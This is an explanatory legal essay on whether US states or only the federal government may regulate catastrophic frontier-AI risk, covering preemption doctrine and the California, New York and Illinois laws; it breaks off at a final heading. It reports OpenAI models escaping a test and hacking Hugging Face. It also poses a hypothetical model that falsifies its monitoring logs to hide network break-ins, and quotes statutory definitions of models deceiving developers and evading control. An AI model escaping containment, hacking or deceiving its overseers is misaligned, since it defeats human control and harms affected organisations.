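# Catastrophic AI risk and exclusive federal authority in the United States

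## The question and the law needed to follow it

In the United States, the federal government and the fifty states both make law, and they disagree over which of them may regulate catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence. The dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which lawmakers usually define by the computing power used to train them. A catastrophic risk here is the risk that such a model contributes to mass death or very large damage, either through misuse or through its own actions.

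The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers to publish a document describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Those risks include expert-level help in making a biological weapon and a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Suppose a developer refuses, arguing that biological weapons and cyberattacks are matters of national security, which is a federal responsibility, and that only the federal government may therefore require the document. If the developer is right, the duty is void in California and any other state that imposes it, even if Congress has put nothing in its place. If the developer is wrong, one state legislature can set terms for companies everywhere, because these laws apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety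 Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) points out.

So far the White House has come closer to giving this answer than some of the developers. In February 2026 it wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans, and the bill died there (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law, after its own models had escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). California sued OpenAI over the hack in November under the state's general public nuisance law. OpenAI's spokesman complained in a reply to the Associated Press that the suit singled the company out, but did not object, in the parts quoted,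 that California lacked the authority to sue (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

### Federal and state power

The federal government has only the powers that the Constitution gives it, which lawyers call enumerated powers. Congress may regulate commerce among the states and with foreign nations, declare war and raise armies. The President commands the armed forces and makes treaties with the Senate's consent. "National security" is a modern label for several of these powers taken together and is not itself an enumerated power, so anyone who argues that the whole subject belongs to the federal government has to say which enumerated power supports that claim.

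States don't need a list of powers in the Constitution, because they hold a general power to protect the health, safety and welfare of their people, which lawyers call the police power. Fire codes, restaurant inspections and medical licences all rest on it. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states, or to the people, whatever the Constitution neither gives to the federal government nor denies to the states. Congress has no general police power. The Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools in *United States v. Lopez* (1995) partly because the government's theory would have turned Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce into one.

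State and federal powers often overlap. A state may regulate a chemical plant because the plant could poison its neighbours, and Congress may regulate the same plant because it sells across state lines. This concurrent authority is normal in American law, so it is not enough for the developer to show that Congress could regulate frontier models, which hardly anyone doubts.

Under the Supremacy Clause in Article VI, the Constitution, federal statutes made under it, and treaties are the supreme law of the land, and state judges must follow them over conflicting state law. The clause does not divide subjects between the federal government and the states, and it applies only when someone can identify a federal law that takes priority over the state one.

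### Preemption

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. The simplest kind is express preemption, where Congress writes the displacement into a statute. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) gives the example of airline deregulation, in which Congress also barred the states from regulating the carriers' prices, routes and services. Congress can therefore displace state rules without imposing equally burdensome federal ones, but it has to pass a statute to do so.

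In field preemption, federal law regulates a subject so completely that states may not regulate it, whether or not a statute says so. A state law in an occupied field is invalid even if it agrees with federal policy. Burbank, California, barred jets from taking off at its airport between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. No federal statute expressly forbade the curfew, but the Supreme Court struck it down 5–4 in *City of Burbank v. Lockheed Air Terminal* (1973) because federal control of aircraft noise was already pervasive.

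Conflict preemption is narrower because it displaces only state rules that conflict with federal law. One form applies when a company cannot obey both laws at once. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), patients argued that state law required makers of generic drugs to carry stronger warnings, but they lost because federal rules required those makers to copy the brand-name label. The other form applies when a company can obey both laws but the state rule frustrates the federal rule's purpose. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court rejected a state damages claim that would in effect have made airbags compulsory, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among airbags and other restraints. This "obstacle" form is more flexible because it depends on how broadly a judge describes the federal purpose.

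Courts begin with a presumption against preemption, which puts the burden on whoever attacks the state law. In *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator* (1947), a complainant had asked an Illinois commission to act against grain warehouses that held federal licences. The Supreme Court started from the assumption that Congress does not displace the states' historic police powers unless that is its "clear and manifest purpose". Illinois still lost on every matter that the federal warehouse statute covered, because Congress had amended the statute to make federal authority over licensed warehouses exclusive.

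The Court has since narrowed the presumption. In *United States v. Locke* (2000), it declined to apply the presumption to Washington State's rules for oil tankers because the federal government had a long history of regulating shipping. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), it dropped the presumption where a statute contains an express preemption clause. For frontier AI, much will depend on how a court describes the subject. If SB 53 is a safety disclosure rule for companies doing business in California, it looks like an ordinary use of the police power, and the presumption should help the state. If it is a rule about weapons of mass destruction, the developer can point to a long federal presence and argue that the presumption never arises.

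### Three claims about exclusivity

"Catastrophic AI risk is a federal matter" can mean that the Constitution already excludes the states, that existing federal law or policy excludes them, or that Congress ought to exclude them. Each of these claims needs different evidence, but people switch between them, often within a sentence.

**The constitutional claim.** On this view the states have no authority even if Congress never acts. Alexander Hamilton set out a demanding test for such claims in *Federalist No. 32* (1788). He recognised exclusive federal power in only three situations:

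- the Constitution calls the power exclusive, as with Congress's authority over the federal capital;
- it gives a power to the Union and forbids it to the states, as with duties on imports;
- it gives the Union a power that a state could not also exercise without contradiction, for which his example was a uniform rule of naturalization.

The inconvenience of having two regulators was not enough for him. The Constitution expressly bars states from making treaties and, without Congress's consent, from keeping troops in peacetime or going to war unless invaded or in imminent danger. It does not expressly bar them from requiring developers to publish a safety document. The developer would therefore have to show, from precedent, that the Constitution implicitly excludes the states from some wider subject, and that SB 53 regulates that subject and not only affects it. The size of the possible disaster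 proves neither point. The *Rice* presumption also fits the claim poorly, because it concerns what Congress intended, which is irrelevant here.

For the **existing-law claim**, the developer must identify a federal law now in force and show that it preempts SB 53 expressly, by occupying the field, or through conflict. The law can be a statute or a regulation that Congress gave an agency power to issue. A policy statement usually doesn't qualify, but it can when the President acts on his own constitutional power, an exception that matters in foreign affairs.

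Most federal action against state AI laws has been policy rather than legislation. Broadband Breakfast, in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), counted an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement as the main attempts, "none of them a statute". The framework is a non-binding list of recommendations to Congress, according to *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The proposed statement, from the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, at least takes the form of a preemption argument that a law like Colorado's AI Act, which deals with discrimination by automated systems, gives way where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission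 has no authority to preempt state law. Even Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom, who wants federal control, called Congress "the only branch with the authority for broad preemption" in a piece for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF (2026)).

The **legislative claim** is a recommendation about what Congress should do, and no court can prove it right. It depends on practical evidence about whether federal agencies understand these models better than state agencies do, whether differing rules make anyone safer, and what harm a gap in regulation would do. A person can hold this view and still think that SB 53 is valid today. According to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), Doug Fiefia, the Republican legislator who wrote the Utah bill, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he opposes broad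 preemption and says that states have stepped in because Congress has not acted.

The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026) also makes the legislative claim, in words that are easy to mistake for the constitutional one. It recommends that Congress not permit states to regulate AI development, because development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications". That may be a good reason to pass a statute, but it does not establish that the states are already barred from regulating development. The Framework would also leave states their "traditional police powers" to enforce generally applicable laws against AI developers. Asking Congress for a statute does not concede that the states are free to act in the meantime, since a government may want a statute simply to end the argument. But a developer that refused to comply with SB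 53 could not defend itself in court by citing a recommendation that Congress has not adopted.

### The patchwork argument

The White House's sentence also combines two reasons that the law treats separately. "Inherently interstate" is part of the economic argument that fifty sets of rules cost too much. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, told the panel Keith covered that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most and may drive some services out of a state. His group's chief economist has estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast, in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), noted that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption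 and productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it gives little idea of what a disclosure duty on a handful of frontier developers would cost.

In court this argument takes the form of the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that judges infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce. It stops states from discriminating against out-of-state business or burdening interstate trade too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law on the subject. Because the doctrine concerns a law's effect on trade, it applies to laws about ordinary goods as well as AI. A state can defend its law by showing that it treats out-of-state businesses equally and that its benefits justify the burden on trade. That defense doesn't work against the national-security argument, which concerns the law's subject. If that argument succeeds, the law is invalid even if it is fair and barely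 burdens trade.

Elon Musk's company xAI used the trade argument against Colorado's AI Act in April 2026. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) reports xAI's objection that the act applied to any system affecting even one Colorado resident, wherever the company built or ran it. It reports that xAI also argued that the act failed the *Pike* test, which weighs a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefit. The objection about reach became harder to win after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let stand a California ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although nearly all the farms concerned were in other states.

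The lawsuits so far have barely tested the national-security argument. The Justice Department joined the Colorado case on equal-protection grounds. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reports that the department's task force may challenge state AI laws on grounds of interstate commerce, existing federal regulations or illegality in general. The last could cover a foreign-affairs claim, but the mandate doesn't mention one. Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, is also fighting a California law on disclosing training data, and Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* lists its grounds as free speech, property and vagueness. Jung, whom WLF published, called the Colorado case the task force's first win because the court blocked enforcement. But Broadband Breakfast reported that Colorado's attorney general had already agreed to a pause,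 and that the state replaced the act before any court ruled on the suits. The case is therefore poor evidence about the law on any of these points.

### The position in December 2026

Three states now have frontier AI safety laws. California's has been in effect since January 2026, New York's governor signed one in December 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law whose main duties start in January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). There is no comprehensive federal statute. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, and the main House bill is being revised to displace only state laws weaker than its own terms, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Until Congress passes such a statute, a developer that wants to refuse to comply with California's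 law because only the federal government has authority over the matter must base that claim on the Constitution or on federal laws written for other purposes.

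## What state frontier AI laws require and where they yield to federal authority

California, New York and Illinois have passed nearly the same law. Governor Gavin Newsom described California's SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it in September 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act was originally different. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Illinois then passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which uses the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI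 Safety Law* (2026).

A ruling that only the federal government may regulate catastrophic risk would therefore threaten all three laws. A narrower ruling about a conflict with one federal rule might not threaten all three, because the laws have different provisions for such conflicts.

### Who and what the laws cover

The laws apply to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. Most duties fall only on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Both thresholds are the same in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and SB 53, which AGORA's *California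 SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces.

The definition of catastrophic risk is also the same. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

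- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The harms in this definition resemble national-security threats, but the definition covers cyberattacks only when humans are not overseeing the model. If foreign intelligence officers used a model to attack a power grid and supervised it throughout, the attack would fall outside the definition.

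### What developers have to do

A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework covering ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models inside the company. The California and New York frameworks are nearly identical, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as fully so, but New York requires developers to explain "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires them only to describe their approach.

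Developers also publish a short report with each new model. Large developers include summaries of their risk assessments in it, and every three months they normally send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. None of the three laws sets a minimum level of safety for models. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further.

The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, audits and penalties.

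| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | The same | The same |
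| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Disclosure statement | Not required | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |

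Only the state's attorney general can sue for these civil penalties, and only against large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents.

New York and Illinois come closest to licensing. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. A developer that fails to file can be penalized $1,000 a day. But the statement mostly covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and neither state's act lists safety grounds for rejecting it.

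*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies Illinois as the first state to require independent audits. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and transparency rules. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

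California has since moved toward voluntary audits. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, under which a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risk. The agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require developers to hire these auditors. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that meets the standards counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Amendments in August removed a proposed state AI safety commission from the bill, according to BSA, a software trade group. At the same time as SB 813, Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports.

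### The clauses on federal authority

All three frontier laws exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from catastrophic risk. If the Air Force might use a model to plan a lawful strike that kills more than 50 people, the developer does not have to treat that as a catastrophic risk in its framework. None of the laws specifies who decides whether the strike is lawful.

The exclusion covers less than it appears to, because it is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, and the duty to report incidents only partly depends on that definition. Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

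- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- death or bodily injury that results from losing control of a model;
- death or bodily injury that results from someone gaining unauthorized access to a model's weights, changing them or stealing them;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

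The items on lost control and on weights do not mention catastrophic risk, so the federal exclusion doesn't apply to them. If a frontier model steering an Army vehicle escaped control and broke a soldier's leg, the developer would have to report it, even though the Army was acting lawfully. But if foreign spies stole a model's weights and nobody was harmed, none of the three laws would require the developer to report the theft.

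Developers may redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or U.S. national security, or to comply with federal law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. They do not need a federal official to agree to the redactions. This power covers only published documents. Incident reports go to the state privately, and all three laws exempt them from public-records requests.

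State officials must leave out of their annual public reports anything that would compromise national security. Officials in California and Illinois must also "strongly consider" national security before passing an incident report to anyone else, including the federal government. New York's officials may consider it but don't have to.

A developer may eventually be able to satisfy state law by following a federal standard instead. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. A developer that declares that it intends to follow the designated document then counts as complying with California's incident-reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal standards. Failing to meet them violates state law, so even nonbinding federal guidance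 could become enforceable.

New York has a similar clause, but developers that use it must send the state copies of their incident reports at the same time as they file the originals with the federal government. The Illinois clause covers the whole act, not only incident reporting, and the agency must designate the federal documents that qualify. A document qualifies only if it also requires independent audits substantially equivalent to Illinois's own. Developers could avoid more of the Illinois act this way, but only after the federal government adopted an audit requirement. A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would stop applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. SB 315 has no such clause, so it would remain in force under a weak federal rule unless that rule preempted it.

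SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. The New York and Illinois laws have no such provision. This is the largest concession in any of the three laws, because it lets the executive branch displace parts of SB 53 without going to Congress. For example, the Pentagon could forbid a supplier by contract to discuss faults with anyone outside the department, and the supplier's duty to report to California would no longer cover those faults.

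The act does not define "strictly conflicts", but the phrase suggests that the concession applies only when a developer cannot both honour the contract and obey the act, not when doing both is merely inconvenient. The concession also covers only contracts between the federal body and the developer itself, so a developer whose model reaches the Pentagon through a cloud company's contract might not qualify.

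SB 53 also does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". The Supremacy Clause would have the same effect anyway, so it matters little that the New York and Illinois acts omit this language. All three acts contain severability clauses, so if a court strikes down one duty, the rest should remain in force. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update terms such as "frontier model", and must align them with any federal definition as far as the act's purposes allow.

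### An incident in a model supplied to the Pentagon

Suppose a large developer supplies a frontier model to the Defense Department under a direct contract, and the department runs it on its own network. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, the developer's engineers discover that the model has been hiding attempts to break into other networks by falsifying the logs they use to monitor it. Nobody has been harmed.

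This is probably a critical safety incident. The model deceived its developer to defeat monitoring, no test was under way, and hacking without human oversight is one of the behaviours in the definition of catastrophic risk. The developer would still have to conclude that the episode showed a materially increased risk of a disaster on the scale the laws describe. It could also argue that the risk came from lawful federal activity, which would be a strong argument if the department had ordered the break-ins but a weak one if the model was acting against its instructions.

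The result might be different if the model had fooled only the department's staff, because the laws refer to a model deceiving its developer. A developer often can't see what its model does on a classified network, so some of the most worrying military incidents could go unreported until they caused harm.

If the incident qualifies, and the engineers had enough facts on Monday morning to believe that it did, the developer must report it:

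- to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4;
- to the office in New York's Department of Financial Services by the same time, provided the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York;
- to California's Office of Emergency Services by Tuesday, March 16.

If the model posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, perhaps because the network controlled weapons, the developer would have only until 9 a.m. on Tuesday, March 2 to tell an appropriate authority. Under the laws, the appropriate authority depends on the circumstances and could apparently be a federal one.

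The reports to the states can be brief. All three states require the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer does not have to name the mission or describe the network, and in many cases leaving out those details will be enough to protect military secrets.

A developer sometimes won't be free to report all the facts to a state, and the power to redact published documents doesn't help, because these reports aren't published. If the facts are classified, federal law forbids the developer to share them with state officials who lack clearance, and it overrides state law in California, New York and Illinois. If the facts are unclassified but the contract forbids disclosing them, California lets the developer withhold them but requires it to report the rest. To withhold them in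 New York or Illinois, the developer would have to persuade a court that federal law protects the contract term. If it lost, it would risk a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

The Illinois audit requirement could conflict more sharply with federal law from 2028. The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect national security, the developer may ban note-taking or require the auditor to read the documents on the developer's premises, but the act does not expressly let it refuse access. A developer whose framework includes classified material would have to find an auditor with clearance, or refuse access and rely on federal law.

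### What the clauses concede

Supporters of the laws can treat these clauses as ordinary precautions. The legislatures, California's most of all, have removed many possible conflicts with federal law in advance. On this view, the states concede only that federal law is supreme, and they see catastrophic risk as a responsibility of both levels of government. The governors also describe it as shared. Newsom called for "sustained action from every level of government" when he signed the auditing bills, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). Before signing SB 315, JB Pritzker of Illinois said that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reports.

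A developer challenging the laws could use the same clauses as evidence, because legislators who wrote exceptions for national security, federal contracts and federal operations evidently knew that their laws touched those subjects. This would help the developer argue that SB 53 is really a rule about weapons and security, to which the presumption against preemption should not apply. The developer could also use the politics around the laws to argue that a few states are trying to make security policy for the whole country. The Daily Herald described the Illinois signing as part of a push for a "state-driven national framework in lieu of federal regulations". The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* quotes McNerney, who wrote SB 813, saying that California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or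 unwilling" to do so.

The clauses show that the federal government has an interest in the subject, but that interest does not exclude the states where authority is concurrent. A state legislature also cannot make a subject exclusively federal by writing an exception into its own law. The Illinois act shows how a legislature can claim exclusive authority. To stop the state's cities from making their own rules, it declares the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State". Congress has not enacted a comparable provision to stop the states.

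The clauses also don't protect the laws from the broader federal arguments. However carefully a state law is drafted, it fails if federal law occupies the field or if the Constitution itself excludes the states. Whether the Constitution does so depends on the foreign-affairs cases. The clauses matter more to a developer with a narrow complaint, such as a defense supplier whose contract has a confidentiality term. The supplier would have little to sue over in California, because SB 53 already yields to the contract. In New York or Illinois, a court would have to decide whether federal law overrides the state's.

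## The case for leaving catastrophic risk to the federal government

Most people who want to keep states from regulating catastrophic AI risk accept that frontier models carry serious risks, but they think the federal government should decide how to address them. A company in San Francisco trains one model and offers it everywhere, so a California rule on training also affects users in Ohio, who can't vote in California. State legislators who write rules about biological weapons also have no access to classified intelligence about who is trying to build them.

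In June 2024, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein combined these objections in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, which they wrote in opposition to SB 1047, the bill Newsom later vetoed. Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, and Rozenshtein was a law professor who had worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division.

### What SB 1047 would have required

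The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build the ability to shut it down and write a safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would have prohibited the release of any covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm.

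That ban is the main difference from SB 53, which lets the developer decide how much risk is too much. Under SB 1047, the state's attorney general could have asked a court to decide. A first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, that is $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

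The bill passed in August 2024. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Newsom's veto does little to support the case for exclusive federal authority. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out large models regardless of their use, and that smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. But he rejected the view that California had no role in regulating the technology's national-security implications. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

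### Ball and Rozenshtein's objections

Ball and Rozenshtein doubted that California could regulate catastrophic AI risk. The state had a $60 billion deficit and paid government salaries, yet the draft bill they reviewed would have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee some of the most complex technology in existence. They also asked how legislators without classified information could weigh safety against the "hobbling of a geopolitically crucial industry". The legislature later replaced the division with a nine-member board, which was to include an expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and another in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. This partly addressed the concern about staff, but not the concern about legislators' lack of classified information.

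They considered their objection about representation more fundamental. They conceded that SB 1047 was "a good bet" for anyone who believed that a catastrophe was likely soon and that preventing it was worth delaying useful AI. But Americans disagree on both points, and because most of the leading developers are in California, its legislature could settle the question for people in other states, who did not elect it.

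Ball and Rozenshtein concluded that congressional restraint might be "a deliberate choice" rather than a simple failure by Congress to do its job. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, asked participants in a series of Senate forums how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction or another catastrophe. The following year his bipartisan working group proposed $32 billion for AI research and the enforcement of existing laws. Its only request on testing models before release was that committees work out when a requirement would be justified. Neither major-party presidential candidate was calling for safety rules on models.

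Ball and Rozenshtein asked Congress to bar states from licensing models, imposing technical safety standards on them and, in most cases, making developers liable for what users do. States would still decide, for example, how employers could use AI in hiring. They did not necessarily oppose federal licensing or safety standards, and they did not argue that SB 1047 would be void without a new statute. Of the three claims about exclusivity, theirs is the legislative one.

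Their comparison with electrical outlets weakens their case. They pointed out that outlets are the same in every state because the standards are national, but American wiring rules are mostly state and local law, which legislatures and city councils adopt from a model code that a private association publishes. Americans got uniform outlets without giving the federal government exclusive authority over them, and the three frontier AI laws became nearly uniform in a similar way.

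### Frazier's constitutional argument

In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI law at the University of Texas, argues on constitutional grounds that threats to national security and economic stability place frontier models "squarely and exclusively" under the national government. If Congress does nothing about such a threat, he writes, its inaction does not permit the states to step in.

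Frazier's main example is biological weapons. He argues that AI has made them easier to create and use, and that defenses have not kept up. He cites researchers at Georgia Tech and Yale who warned that the country should prepare for synthetic pathogens that nobody detects or contains. A single state can't prepare the whole country for that. Frazier adds that state laws must not hold up the national effort, but he doesn't explain how a law like SB 53 would do so. A published account of how a developer tests for biological risks might even help the effort.

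Frazier has a better argument about training. In reply to *National Pork Producers v. Ross*, the case about California's pork ban, he says that a farmer can build separate pens for California's pigs, while a developer can't afford a separate training run for each state. In September 2025 he told a House subcommittee that "a pig is a pig", but that a model trained under one state's rules differs from a model trained under another's (*Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, 2025). The distinction is less clear than this suggests, because the pork producers lost despite making a similar complaint. They had argued that packers cut up each hog and sell the pieces in many states, so farmers would have to change how they raised pigs for customers elsewhere too. Still, retraining a frontier model would cost far more than rebuilding a pigpen, and a court might give that some weight.

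Frazier would still leave states to govern the use of AI within their borders, including in policing, schools and health care. He would also encourage them to act against deceptive practices and "specify disclosure obligations in specific contexts". In a later article, *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* (2025), he praised SB 53 for requiring regular review of its definitions.

The same article contains a draft bill that would preempt state rules on AI development, including safety-testing requirements, for three years, though states could apply for waivers. The waivers make sense if his objection is about interstate commerce, because Congress may allow states to do things that the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid. They fit less well with the idea that frontier safety belongs by its nature to the national government alone.

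### The White House and the companies

The White House adopted the distinction between developing and using AI in its March 2026 framework. The framework asks Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, partly for reasons of foreign policy and national security, but to let them keep their general police powers, their zoning authority over data centers, and control over their own purchases of AI.

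The White House also wants Congress to stop states from penalizing a developer when a third party uses its model unlawfully, which would limit the exception for police powers. If a terrorist used a model to make a pathogen, the state could prosecute the terrorist, but the developer would have a strong argument that the state could not penalize it for the attack.

The framework would not create a new federal regulator to replace the states. The White House opposes any new rulemaking body for AI and prefers to rely on existing sector-specific agencies and industry-led standards. It is unclear which of those agencies would be responsible for a general-purpose model that helps someone make a weapon. The framework does call for national-security agencies to understand frontier models and plan for their dangers, in consultation with developers. That would give the government information and perhaps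 influence, but would not oblige developers to do anything.

The companies had asked for something similar a year earlier. In a submission to the White House, OpenAI (2025) proposed that developers voluntarily let the federal government test their models. In return, developers would get classified intelligence about threats, easier access to government contracts and protection from state rules on frontier security. OpenAI gave SB 1047 as an example of such rules. The submission also argued that state laws help China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. Chris Lehane, the OpenAI executive who signed it, said that state review would not be "anywhere near as good" as federal review, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

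Fortune (2025) pointed out that most of the leading companies, including OpenAI, had already agreed to voluntary testing under President Biden. States would therefore have given up their authority largely in exchange for something the companies were already doing. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) covered the subject more briefly and called preemption of state laws on frontier models "properly a federal prerogative". Both companies wanted Congress to enact it, and OpenAI's submission acknowledged in a footnote that preemption "will require an act of Congress". These submissions record what the companies wanted in early 2025. OpenAI had changed its emphasis by August 2026, when it asked California to strengthen SB 53.

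### The argument step by step

Put together, and in its strongest form, the argument runs as follows:

1. Frontier models could contribute to a biological, cyber or military disaster that crosses state lines. (Empirical)
2. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so one state's rules change what everyone gets. (Empirical)
3. State rules could slow American developers enough to weaken the country against China. (Empirical)
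4. Governing these risks takes classified intelligence and specialist staff, which the federal government has and the states lack. (Empirical)
5. People throughout the country should have a say, through representatives they elect, in how much risk the country accepts. (Democratic representation)
6. Congress has the power to regulate frontier models nationally. (Legal)
7. When a subject is national in these ways, states may not regulate it, even if Congress has not done so. (Legal)

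Someone who accepts the first six has good reason to want a preemption statute. A developer that wants to ignore SB 53 today also needs the seventh to be true. Frazier asserts it, but the others mostly do not rely on it.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, which the states wrote into their own definitions of catastrophic risk. The second is true of a law that changes how developers train or release models, as SB 1047 would have. It fits SB 53 poorly, because a developer can publish one framework that satisfies California, New York and Illinois, and people in Ohio will get the same model as before. The second premise would be stronger if states required particular safeguards inside the model. A developer could then withhold the model from a state with such a requirement, but Frazier reasonably assumes that few would give up California's customers.

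In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), law professor Gilad Abiri disputes the premise about China. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If a lead disappears that quickly, he argues, a country gains little by giving up safeguards to get it, and doing so may also make it easier for its enemies to obtain weapons knowledge. This gives reason to doubt that lighter regulation makes the country safer, but it does not favor state regulators over federal ones, since a reader could agree with all of it and want strict rules from Congress alone.

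### Whether a duty to disclose needs classified knowledge

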